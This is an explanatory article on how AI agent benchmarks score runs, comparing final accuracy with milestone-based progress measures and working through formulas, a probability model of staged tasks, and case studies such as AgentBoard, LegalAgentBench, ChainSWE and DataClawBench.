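# When final accuracy and milestone progress rank AI agents differently

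## How agent benchmarks score and rank runs

An AI agent is a language model together with software, called the scaffold, that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The scaffold passes the model's requests to the tools, returns the results, and repeats this until the model answers or runs out of time. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known solutions. Most published rankings are based only on the share of tasks each agent got right, but some benchmarks also record how far each attempt got before it ended. The two measures often rank agents in the same order. When they don't, it is hard to tell at first whether the agents really differ or the scoring is at fault.

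A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, along with the record of its steps. Anthropic prefers the terms "trial" for the attempt and "transcript" for the record. A benchmark tests the model and its scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also points out. The same model in a different scaffold is therefore scored as a different agent.

### Two runs with the same wrong answer

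Here is a data-analysis task much simpler than the financial questions in *DataClawBench* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The agent gets a folder of unlabelled tables and is asked for the company Northfield's percentage share of furniture revenue in its province in 2022. To answer correctly, the agent must find Northfield's province, the company's 2022 revenue (40 million) and the province's total furniture revenue (800 million). It then divides 40 by 800 and answers 5 per cent.

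Suppose two runs fail. The first opens a few tables unrelated to Northfield, stops searching and guesses 20 per cent. The second finds the province and both revenue figures, but divides 800 by 40 instead of 40 by 800, gets 20 and also answers 20 per cent.

Final accuracy treats these runs as identical. It is the share of tasks whose final answer a checker judges correct. For N tasks with one run each:

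final accuracy = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / N

where aᵢ is 1 if the answer to task i is correct and 0 otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the same formula under the name task success rate, plus a graded version in which each task earns something between 0 and 1. Some tasks have no written answer to check, so the checker looks at what the agent changed. Anthropic's example is a flight-booking agent that announces a booking: the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Success rates of this kind are still the dominant way to measure agents, according to the review of metrics in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026).

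### Milestones and progress

To separate the two Northfield runs, the benchmark's designers need to write down in advance what a run should find on the way. Each such intermediate result is a milestone. The Northfield task has three: the province, the company's revenue and the industry's revenue. The progress of a run is then

pᵢ = milestones reached in run i / milestones in the task

which is 0/3 for the guess and 3/3 for the botched division. A run can therefore have full progress and a wrong answer. Some designers count the final answer as one more milestone, and on that rule the second run scores 3/4.

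In *AgentQuest*, Gioacchini, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) explain how progress relates to success. If a task's only milestone is its solution, the two measures are the same, and each further milestone makes the progress measure finer. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, one of their tasks, the milestones are the digits of the code. If the code is 5618, a guess of 2318 scores 0.5 because two of its four digits are in the right place. They ran a GPT-4 agent on 15 instances of each of four puzzles, enough for a demonstration but not much more. The agent solved 20 per cent of the riddles, with an average progress of 0.46. It solved none of the Sudoku puzzles and averaged only 0.08.

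A milestone is a result that a run can reach by different routes. Anthropic's guide warns that checking for a particular sequence of tool calls produces brittle tests, since agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not anticipate. The same guide recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. For example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Milestones are meant to give that credit without prescribing the route, and how well this works depends on whether every good route passes through them.

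### Three averages that share a name

"Progress" in a results table can mean at least three different averages, and they can give quite different numbers for the same agent.

The most common is the average over all runs, successes included. Another is failed-run progress, which leaves out every run with a correct answer:

failed-run progress = sum of pᵢ over failed runs / number of failed runs

The goal progress rate (GPR) of Zhang and colleagues is a score of this kind, but it measures only how far an agent gets on the tasks it fails. Each agent's average therefore covers a different set of tasks.

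Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, define a third average for agents that attempt each task several times. They take the highest progress among k attempts at a task, then average those maxima over tasks, and call the result MaxProgressRate@k. It is the partial-credit counterpart of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent has made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, then

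pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. An agent with two successes in five attempts has a pass@2 of 0.7, because three of the ten possible pairs contain no success.

An invented example shows how much these averages can differ. An agent attempts five tasks. It solves two, with full progress on both, and fails three, with progress of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Its final accuracy is 0.40, and its average progress is 0.60 over all runs and 0.33 over failed runs. It then attempts the same five tasks again, with progress of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0, an average of 0.55. The better attempt at each task gives 1, 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0, an average of 0.70, which is higher than the average for either round. Anyone comparing progress scores from two benchmarks should first check which average each one reports.

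### Measuring disagreement between two rankings

Once every agent has a final accuracy and a progress score, researchers can rank the agents twice and compare. For a single agent, the rank divergence is its rank by final accuracy minus its rank by progress. A positive number means that the agent ranks better on progress. Here are four invented agents:

| Agent | Final accuracy (%) | Accuracy rank | Progress (%) | Progress rank | Rank divergence d | d² |
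|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 52 | 1 | 61 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Birch | 47 | 2 | 48 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Cedar | 41 | 3 | 66 | 1 | +2 | 4 |
| Dogwood | 30 | 4 | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Cedar is third on accuracy and first on progress, which pushes Alder and Birch down a place each.

The Spearman correlation condenses the whole comparison into one number between 1 (same order) and −1 (reversed order). For n agents without ties:

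ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared rank differences in the table add up to 6, and n(n² − 1) is 4 × 15 = 60, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. With only four agents, ρ changes in large steps. If only two neighbours had swapped places, ρ would have been 0.8, the highest possible value below 1.

The formula also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Cedar leads Alder by five points on progress, but a lead of a tenth of a point would have given the same ranks and the same 0.4. A low correlation may therefore be mostly noise when agents have nearly equal scores, and a high correlation can hide an agent that made far more progress than its neighbours without overtaking any of them. The two early benchmarks below show why it helps to look at the scores as well as the ranks.

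### AgentBoard and the first progress rate

In *AgentBoard*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced a progress rate for language-model agents and reported it beside the success rate. They objected that success rate alone counts a nearly finished task and a barely started one as the same failure. They assembled 1,013 task environments of nine kinds, including household chores in a text world, adventure games, online shopping and spreadsheet editing. The method is still in use, but the scores are out of date because the models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are several generations old.

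State matching, one of the two forms of progress rate, applies when software can directly compare the current state of the world with the goal. The score is the share of the goal's conditions that currently hold. If the goal is "block A is on block B, and block B is on the table" and both blocks are on the table, one of the two conditions holds and the score is 0.5. For spreadsheets, the score is the share of cells that match the finished sheet.

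Other tasks have no such natural distance to the goal, and for those the researchers labelled subgoals by hand. To put a clean egg in the microwave, an agent has to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it in the sink and put it in the microwave. Text patterns detect each step in the environment's replies, so opening the fridge moves the agent from 0 to 0.25. In both forms the progress rate at any moment is the highest score reached so far:

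progress rate at step t = highest matching score at any step from 0 to t

An agent that gets halfway and then undoes its own work keeps its 0.5. (Gioacchini and colleagues chose differently, and in some of their puzzles progress can fall during a run.)

Hand-labelled subgoals work only if every solution passes through them. Ma and colleagues therefore rewrote the tasks that allowed several sets of subgoals. For example, an agent in a science simulation could vaporize a liquid with either a stove or a blast furnace, so they changed the instructions to specify the stove. They edited under 5 per cent of all problems in this way, but 40 per cent of those in that simulation.

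Ma and colleagues also checked the scores against human judgement. For eight of the nine kinds of task, they collected 60 runs by three models. Four of the paper's authors rated each run's progress as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent without seeing the automatic score. The average human rating and the automatic score had a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, above 0.95 on every task. That is very high, but the raters belonged to the team that designed the measure, so they probably shared its idea of what counts as progress. Mixing finished runs with runs that barely began also raises a correlation. Agreement on which of two failed runs got further could be much weaker, and the published figure doesn't measure it separately.

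The main finding was that progress rate distinguishes between models better than success rate does. The main example is a pair of small open models, Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b. Their success rates of 2.1 and 3.9 per cent look equally negligible, while their progress rates were 18.9 and 24.6 per cent. The gap is wider on progress rate, but the order is the same. The order on success rate also held when the researchers repeated the runs, since averaging their figures for the nine kinds of task gives about 2.0 and 3.6 per cent.

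The adventure games are a better example. Thirteen of the 19 models finished none of the 20 games, so they tied with a success rate of zero, but their progress rates ranged from 0 to 20.4 per cent.

CodeLlama-34b and CodeLlama-13b did change places. The larger model led on progress, 30.0 to 25.8 per cent, but trailed on success, 7.6 to 10.0 per cent. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the larger model often failing to issue the "finish" action in tool-using tasks. On database queries, it made more progress than the smaller model (60.0 against 52.5 per cent) but completed about half as many tasks (13.3 against 25.0 per cent). They favour progress rate here because a quirk of one model distorts it less, though a user who needs the task finished might prefer success rate.

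Reversals like this were rare across the table. For all 19 models, average success and average progress have a Spearman correlation of 0.97. No model moved more than three places between the two rankings, and some of that movement is within the noise. The models ranked third to eighth on progress are within five points of each other, and repeated runs of one of them, GPT-3.5, gave a confidence interval of about three points either side.

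### LegalAgentBench and a leader that changes

*LegalAgentBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported a case where the model in first place depended on the measure, though the models it tested are now outdated. The benchmark uses keywords to score 300 tasks in Chinese law. One task asks which courts are in the same area as the Beijing First Intermediate People's Court. The two answer keywords are the names of the courts, and the one intermediate keyword is the district where they are. Success is the share of answer keywords that appear in the agent's output. Progress is the share of all keywords, answer and intermediate, that appear, averaged over all tasks. An agent that names the district and one of the courts gets 1/2 for success and 2/3 for progress.

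So "success" here already includes partial credit, and the answer counts towards progress. As Li and colleagues describe the matching, the intermediate keywords have to appear in the agent's answer. If that description is literal, an agent that looks up the district, uses it correctly and replies with just the two courts loses progress for leaving out the district.

Li and colleagues tested eight models in three scaffolds. The reversal occurs in ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between a short piece of reasoning and a single tool call. There GPT-4o had the highest success rate and GLM-4-Plus the highest progress rate. (The two lead authors did the work as interns at Zhipu AI, the company that develops the GLM models.) They write that GLM-4-Plus was ahead on progress "across all tasks". Their own breakdown supports this for the overall average only. "Hops" in the table are the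 steps in a chain of look-ups, and all scores are percentages:

| Task type (number of tasks) | Success, GPT-4o | Success, GLM-4-Plus | Progress, GPT-4o | Progress, GLM-4-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hop (80) | 92.6 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| 2 hops (80) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 79.4 | 78.4 |
| 3 hops (60) | 75.0 | 64.2 | 64.0 | 62.3 |
| 4 hops (40) | 64.2 | 61.7 | 48.3 | 57.9 |
| 5 hops (20) | 61.2 | 43.0 | 48.8 | 40.3 |
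| Writing (20) | 65.4 | 76.6 | 51.2 | 62.7 |
| All (300) | 79.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 72.8 |

GPT-4o made more progress than GLM-4-Plus on four of the six task types. GLM-4-Plus still led overall in progress, by 0.8 points, because of the four-hop and writing tasks, which make up 60 of the 300 tasks. It also led in success on the writing tasks, so the models rank differently on progress and success only in the four-hop tasks.

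The reversal does not appear in the other two scaffolds. In both, GLM-4-Plus beat GPT-4o on success and progress, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat both models on each measure. Even within ReAct, the success and progress rankings of the eight models are close, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95. Two pairs of adjacent models swapped places, including the pair at the top.

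## Why two scores of the same runs can disagree

An agent that solves more tasks usually also gets further on the tasks it fails, so accuracy and progress tend to rank agents the same way. A simple probability model shows how two agents must differ for the rankings to disagree, which depends partly on whether a run has to reach the milestones in order.

### A task as a chain of milestones

Suppose a task has M milestones in a fixed order, and the last one is the correct final answer. An agent that has passed all the earlier milestones passes milestone j with probability p_j. A run that misses a milestone gets no further. The probability of passing at least the first j milestones is then

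R_j = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_j

and the expected scores over many runs are

accuracy = R_M

progress = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_M) / M

failed-run progress = (progress − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy)

The last formula works because every successful run has a progress of 1. Subtracting accuracy removes the successful runs from the total, and dividing by the failure rate averages the rest over the failed runs.

In the simplest case, an agent has the same p at every milestone of every task. Its accuracy is then p^M, which falls quickly as tasks get longer: even with p = 0.99, accuracy drops below one half at 69 milestones. With four milestones, the scores are:

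| p | Accuracy | Progress | Failed-run progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.34 |

All three scores rise with p, whatever the number of milestones. Accuracy and progress rise because both consist of powers of p. Among failed runs, the chance of stopping after exactly k milestones is proportional to p^k, so a higher p shifts failures towards later milestones. If each agent had a single p, the three scores would always rank agents in the same order, apart from noise.

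Noise matters most for failed-run progress because its range is narrow. With a constant p, it stays below one half however good the agent is. If two agents with p = 0.7 and p = 0.9 run a benchmark of 100 four-milestone tasks, their accuracies are 42 points apart, but chance would still reverse their order on failed-run progress in roughly one comparison out of ten.

A constant p is a reasonable first approximation for some tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time could explain how success falls on longer tasks. Under that assumption, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work would have a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three shapes of decline over 10,664 runs, and this geometric decline fitted best in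 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the others, the agent's success rate stayed nearly perfect up to some task length and then fell sharply.

Accuracy and progress can agree even when some milestones are harder than others. If one agent's p_j is at least as high as another's at every milestone, it can't score lower on either measure. A reversal requires each agent to have a higher p_j than the other on at least one milestone.

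### How two agents can swap places

Agents X and Y have their weak points at opposite ends of a four-milestone task:

| Agent | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | Accuracy | Progress | Failed-run progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Y | 1, 1, 1, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Agent X fails at the start in half of its runs and finishes the task in the other half. Agent Y always completes three quarters of the task and then usually fails. X ranks first on accuracy, and Y ranks first on both progress scores.

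Failed-run progress can rise when an agent gets worse. If X's chance at the last milestone falls from 1 to 0.5, its accuracy drops to 0.25 and its progress to 0.44, but its failed-run progress rises from 0 to 0.25 because some of its failures now happen at the last milestone.

Real agents do differ in where they fail. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built computer-security tasks in which an agent has to find a piece of information, carry out other actions and then use what it found. Many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures came before it found the information, and it usually finished the task once it had. With the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, much of the failure came afterwards. The researchers tested this diagnosis by giving the agent a short hint relevant to the search. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the information in 95.4 per cent of runs with the hint, compared with 65.5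 per cent with an uninformative message of the same length. Gemini 3.7 Flash found it less often with the hint.

Where runs typically fail also varies between benchmarks. On DataClawBench, Zhang and colleagues found that most agents miss one of the early milestones, while the strongest agent tends to fail later. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested long sequences of requests to online services. On the sequences that at least one model passed, 77 per cent of failing runs had done all the work correctly and failed only in delivering the answer.

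The two scores can also rank agents differently because the agents are weak on different tasks. Suppose every task has ten milestones. One agent finishes half the tasks and passes no milestones on the rest, so its accuracy and progress are both 0.50. Another passes nine milestones on every task but finishes none, so its accuracy is 0 and its progress is 0.90.

The two scores can rank agents in opposite orders even when each agent's p is constant within every task, so that no task has a weak point. With four milestones, an agent with p = 1 on half the tasks and p = 0 on the other half scores 0.50 on both accuracy and progress. An agent with p = 0.8 on every task has lower accuracy (0.41) but higher progress (0.59).

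The two scores disagree mildly in *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents fix chains of related bugs, nearly always three to a chain, in the same code. If each bug is treated as a milestone, the share of bugs fixed is a progress score. In the simplest of the scaffold settings, GPT-5.4-mini fixed 41.8 per cent of the bugs and completed 15 of the 100 chains. Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed 36.5 per cent but completed 18 chains, because more of its fixes fell in the same chains. Outside the chains they completed, GPT-5.4-mini fixed about 32 per cent of the bugs and Gemini about 23 per cent. The difference of three chains could easily be due to chance, though.

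Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures differ much more between kinds of task. Kimi-K2.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 overall, 26.3 per cent to 23.4 per cent. But on tasks that require a business decision based on several sources, GPT-5.4 scored 31.2 per cent and Kimi-K2.5 only 4.7 per cent.

### Telling weak stages from hard tasks

Averaging over tasks of different difficulty can make an agent look weaker at some milestones than others, even when its chance of passing is the same at every milestone within a task. Suppose an agent passes each milestone with probability p = 0.9 on half its tasks and p = 0.5 on the others. Among the runs that reach each milestone, the share that pass it is 70 per cent at milestone 1, then 76, 81 and 84 per cent. The share rises because runs on the hard tasks tend to end earlier, so the easy tasks make up more of the runs that reach later milestones.

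*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this problem affects published conclusions about task length. Ord later revised the constant-rate view and concluded that an agent's failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the usual curves of success against task length can't establish this decline, even with more tasks of the same kind, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve.

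Repeated runs help show how much tasks differ. If an agent solves some tasks every time and others never, its average hides large differences between tasks. If its successes and failures are scattered over all tasks, the tasks are more alike. This inference assumes, among other things, that runs of the same task are independent and that task difficulty doesn't change systematically with length. Recording each run's milestones adds direct evidence about where it stopped.

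### Milestones out of order

The reversal between X and Y depends on the rule that a run ends at the first missed milestone. If a run could instead attempt all four milestones independently, accuracy would still be the product of the probabilities, but progress would be their plain average:

progress = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) / M

X would then have a progress of 0.875 and Y 0.85, so X would lead on both scores. Without a fixed order, the two scores can still rank agents differently, but because of uneven abilities rather than late failures. For example, an agent with probabilities of 1, 1, 1 and 0.2 has lower accuracy than one with 0.7 throughout (0.20 against 0.24) but higher progress (0.80 against 0.70).

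Real tasks are often somewhere in between. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of software development, arranges its milestones in a graph. Some milestones can't work without an earlier one, some work less well without it, and others are independent. For robots that handle objects, *MOST* (2026) defines one progress score for subtasks completed in the required order and another for subtasks completed in any order.

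The scoring rule can also take the order of milestones into account. If a run misses milestone 1 but passes the other three, simple counting gives it 3/4. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of website tasks, counts everything that depends on a failed prerequisite as failed, so the run would get 0 if the other three all depended on milestone 1. In DataClawBench, by contrast, the judge may credit an earlier milestone on the evidence of a correct later one, so the same run could get full marks.

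*AndroidLens* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, uses a judge that searches the record for milestones. When milestones are ordered, the judge starts looking for each one after the step that completed the previous one, so it could overlook a milestone that the agent completed early.

### Repairing earlier errors

Agents also recover from mistakes, which the chain model seems to rule out. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in runs on desktop and web tasks. The agents repaired 725 of them without help, typically in two or three steps. On desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8 per cent of its errors, Kimi K2.5 52.7 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.4 per cent.

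Repair is easy to add to the model. If an agent passes a milestone at the first attempt with probability p and repairs a failure with probability r, its overall chance is

p + (1 − p) × r

An agent that passes a milestone on its first attempt with probability p = 0.7 and repairs a failure with probability r = 0.8 passes 94 per cent of milestones. It beats an agent with p = 0.8 and r = 0.5, which passes 90 per cent. If each agent's p and r stay the same throughout the task, including at the final answer, accuracy and progress rank the agents the same way. The rankings can differ if an agent repairs errors well in the middle of a task but cannot fix a wrong final answer, because submitting it ends the run.

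Repairing only some errors may not be enough to complete a task. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents completed 60.0 per cent of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0 per cent when they repaired only some and 20.6 per cent when they repaired none. These are correlations, and easier tasks probably account for part of the difference. Still, an agent that repairs only some of its errors could make more progress with little or no gain in accuracy. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also found that 69.5 per cent of runs with a mistake never solved the task.

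A run occasionally succeeds after failing stages that looked necessary. In *Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark of scientific image reconstruction, Claude 4.6 Opus solved 3 of 22 tasks for which separate tests had found both its plan and its code functions incorrect. Correct parts could also fail to work together, and a milestone list that omits the final assembly step would then show full progress for a failed run.

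### When one stage affects the next

ChainSWE is useful for studying dependence because Jin and colleagues ran the same bugs in two ways. In one, the agent started each bug from code in which human developers had correctly fixed all the earlier ones. In the other, it continued from its own edits, including any mistakes. Averaged over seven models and three scaffold settings, the share of bugs fixed was 58.9 per cent with the human fixes and 36.5 per cent with the agent's own edits, while the share of completed chains fell much less, from 20.0 to 17.0 per cent.

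The chain model explains the difference. An agent's bad edit makes the later bugs harder to fix, but the chain has already failed, so the extra failures reduce progress and leave accuracy unchanged. The third bug shows how strong this effect is. When agents started from correct code, they fixed every bug in only about a third of the chains where they fixed the third one. When they continued from their own edits, they fixed every bug in roughly four in five of those chains. The rules allowed agents continuing from their own edits to fix the third bug after missing an earlier one, but they rarely managed to.

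The later bugs weren't harder in themselves. When GPT-5.5 started from correct code, it fixed 61 per cent of first bugs, 70 per cent of second bugs and 76 per cent of third bugs. When it continued from its own code, those rates were 63, 41 and 28 per cent. In the simplest scaffold setting, 318 of the 663 failures on second and third bugs were on bugs that the same model could fix from correct code.

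An early mistake can also stay hidden for a long time. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original fault typically occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67 per cent of the run later. A run that passes several milestones before it visibly fails may therefore have gone wrong well before the first milestone it missed.

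### Predicting complete runs from separate stages

The product formula predicts how often an agent should complete the whole task from its success rate on each stage. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose using this prediction to check whether long tasks cause any difficulty beyond having more stages. They run the agent on each stage from a prepared starting point where the earlier stages are already complete. An agent that passes one stage 90 per cent of the time and the next 80 per cent of the time should complete both in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of runs.

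If it completes only 30 per cent, there is a shortfall of 42 percentage points. Peng and colleagues express the gap as a ratio, which they call the horizon residual:

horizon residual = ln(predicted success / observed success)

Here the value is ln(0.72 / 0.30) ≈ 0.88. A positive value means complete runs succeed less often than predicted, and a negative value means they succeed more often.

We can also split the residual between stages. Suppose in complete runs the agent passes the first stage 75 per cent of the time, and then the second 40 per cent. The first stage contributes ln(0.90 / 0.75) ≈ 0.18 and the second ln(0.80 / 0.40) ≈ 0.69. Most of the loss appears at the second stage, although an unnoticed mistake in the first could be the cause.

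Peng and colleagues propose the measure but don't calculate it for any benchmark, though ChainSWE's figures allow an estimate. In the correct-code condition, each bug was a separate run, so the 20.0 per cent of chains with every bug fixed can serve as the predicted rate for complete chains. The observed rate was 17.0 per cent, which gives a residual of only 0.16. The residual depends only on complete successes, so it reflects little of the 22-point drop in the share of bugs fixed.

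On APIFlow-Bench the residual is about −0.6. The 19 models passed 74 per cent of the chains of 20 subtasks, while the product of their success rates on the separate subtasks predicts about 41 per cent. This is partly because the chains require less work than their length suggests. The grader checks only the final result and the earlier results that later subtasks depend on. Successful runs typically made 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask.

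Predictions can also be too low when the same tasks are hard at every stage. The agent above, with p = 0.9 on half its tasks and p = 0.5 on the others, averages 70 per cent success at each separately tested stage. Multiplying these averages over four stages gives 0.7⁴ = 24 per cent, but the agent completes 36 per cent of the tasks. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) notes that errors clustered on hard tax cases also make predictions too low, while faulty handovers between stages have the opposite effect. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying the stage success rates within each task before averaging across tasks. For tasks with several valid routes or chances to recover, they recommend simulating the transitions between stages instead of multiplying.

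Even then, an agent's success rate on a short stage may not carry over to a longer task. In four preregistered experiments with two open models, Zhao compared accuracy on the same opening steps when the task ended there and when it had twice as many steps. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version every time. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt, which were there before the model took its first step.

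## DataClawBench: equal accuracy, different failures

On the hard tasks of DataClawBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi-K2.5 have almost the same final accuracy, at 12.3 and 14.0 per cent. But Gemini's failed runs reached 28.7 per cent of their milestones on average, while Kimi's reached 15.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University designed the benchmark to expose such differences. They also recorded where each failed run first went wrong and how it ended.

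### Tasks and data

The 492 tasks come from think-tank consulting work on Chinese companies, industries and government policies. One task is to compare the number of central-government policies covering one company's industry with the number of local policies covering another's. A harder one is to identify which three manufacturing industries would lose the most profit margin if the government cancelled all its tax incentives for research. Every task has a single answer that a grader can check.

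The agent gets a database of about 2.06 million records in 18 tables, with no hint about which tables matter. The researchers replaced company names and slightly altered company figures to protect commercial privacy and make it harder for a model to answer from memory. They deliberately left in missing values, ambiguous names, inconsistent units and irrelevant financial data.

One of Claude Opus 4.6's runs illustrates the noise. The agent needed the median asset turnover (revenue divided by total assets) of Chinese car makers, and its first calculation gave 51,601. The companies had reported their figures in five different units, from single yuan to tens of millions. After converting them, the agent got the correct median of 0.59.

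DataClawBench has 131 easy, 286 medium and 75 hard tasks. For the four mostly numerical kinds of task, difficulty depends on the number of steps in the reference solution: two or three for easy, four or five for medium, and six or more for hard. Experts assigned the levels for the three kinds that require reading long policy documents.

The reference solutions come from a cleaned copy of the database. One expert designed the tasks there, then a second expert and several AI agents independently solved each one and recorded the steps and milestones. A third expert compared the answers and revised the annotation wherever they disagreed, until all the agents endorsed it. Because the copy was clean, the reference steps leave out the searching and data repair that the tested agents have to do, so a task labelled easy can still be hard to start. GPT-5.4 scored 23.1 per cent on easy tasks and 26.5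 per cent on medium ones.

### Agents and settings

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that let the models run Python, read files and use the web. They allowed web searches only for the 39 tasks that compare Chinese companies or industries with foreign-listed ones, and told agents to use only the local database for the rest. Each run had a 1,200-second limit. GLM-5, one of the eight models, judged both the answers and the milestones, including those from its own runs.

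Each model ran with its vendor's default settings, which enabled extended thinking before acting for seven models but not for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 came last overall, which is weak evidence about how it would perform with thinking enabled.

Newer models have replaced all eight. Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra, Qwen4-Max and GLM-5.4 among the releases of November 2026, and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were already available in June, when Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) compared them. By late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its general index and Claude Opus 5.5 first on its coding agent index. The scores below therefore don't show what current agents can do.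 GTML-LAB's public repository, *DataClaw*, has an MIT licence, which makes it easier for others to test newer models.

### How the benchmark scores a run

The judge compares the final answer with the reference answer. If a task asks for several values, the agent gets credit for each correct one, so final accuracy includes some partial credit.

The researchers apparently still count a partly correct answer as wrong when they select runs for the progress scores. The Claude Opus 4.6 runs made 7,358 model requests in total, averaging 12.5 on correctly answered tasks and 18.9 on wrongly answered ones. Those averages fit the total only if about 303 of the 492 tasks counted as correct, but the model's accuracy of 63.4 per cent is equivalent to 312. The same calculation also gives a lower figure than the published accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.7, Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2.

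The goal progress rate (GPR) is the usual progress formula, milestones reached divided by milestones in the task, calculated for wrongly answered tasks. Each milestone here is a named value, such as a company's industry or a national total. A run reaches a milestone when it obtains that value to within 1 per cent in the right context.

GPR ignores how long the agent took. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second score, temporal progress efficiency (TPE), which measures how early the run reached its milestones:

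TPE = sum of 0.9^max(t_j − N, 0) over the milestones reached / number of milestones reached

Here t_j is the step at which the run first reached milestone j, and N is the number of steps in the reference solution. A milestone reached by step N counts as 1, and each step after N multiplies its value by 0.9.

Suppose the reference solution has four steps, and a failed run reaches three of five milestones, at steps 3, 6 and 10. Their values are 1, 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. The run's TPE is (1 + 0.81 + 0.53)/3 = 0.78, and its GPR is 0.60. Another run reaches one milestone at step 3 and then gives up. Its GPR is 0.20, but its TPE is a perfect 1. TPE is easy to misread on its own because an agent can score well by stopping early. It is also undefined for a run that reaches no milestones, since the formula would divide zero by zero.

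A step is one reply from the model together with the results of any tools it called. An agent that makes several tool calls in one reply uses fewer steps, so it can have a higher TPE for the same work.

TPE also covers only wrongly answered tasks. For correct answers, the benchmark has a separate efficiency score, the number of reference steps (N) divided by the number of steps the agent took. In the car-industry run, Claude made 29 requests for a task with four reference steps, for an efficiency of 4/29, or 0.14. Much of the excess came from blocked websites, the mix-up over units and repeated checks of finished arithmetic. Because the answer was correct, this run doesn't count toward GPR or TPE. A correct answer reached by flawed reasoning wouldn't count either, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

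### Accuracy and progress by difficulty

The table gives accuracy and GPR as percentages. The d columns give the rank divergence, which is positive when an agent ranks better on GPR than on accuracy.

| Agent | Easy: accuracy | Easy: GPR | Easy: d | Medium: accuracy | Medium: GPR | Medium: d | Hard: accuracy | Hard: GPR | Hard: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8 | 42.9 | 0 | 62.2 | 45.6 | 0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 0 |
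| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6 | 17.2 | 0 | 44.6 | 40.1 | 0 | 12.3 | 28.7 | +4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 62.6 | 16.3 | −1 | 37.2 | 39.9 | +1 | 19.3 | 26.6 | −1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 45.0 | 11.7 | 0 | 40.0 | 24.9 | −2 | 16.2 | 24.0 | −1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.0 | 16.4 | +3 | 35.8 | 28.7 | +1 | 8.9 | 22.4 | +3 |
| GLM-5 | 45.8 | 7.3 | −3 | 33.0 | 23.8 | −1 | 12.6 | 20.0 | −1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 41.2 | 9.5 | +1 | 22.6 | 23.7 | 0 | 14.0 | 15.0 | −4 |
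| GPT-5.4 | 23.1 | 6.0 | 0 | 26.5 | 24.2 | +1 | 12.0 | 18.8 | 0 |

The accuracy and GPR rankings diverge most on the hard tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks sixth on accuracy and second on GPR, while Kimi-K2.5 ranks fourth on accuracy and last on GPR. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two agents look comparable by outcome but are fundamentally different.

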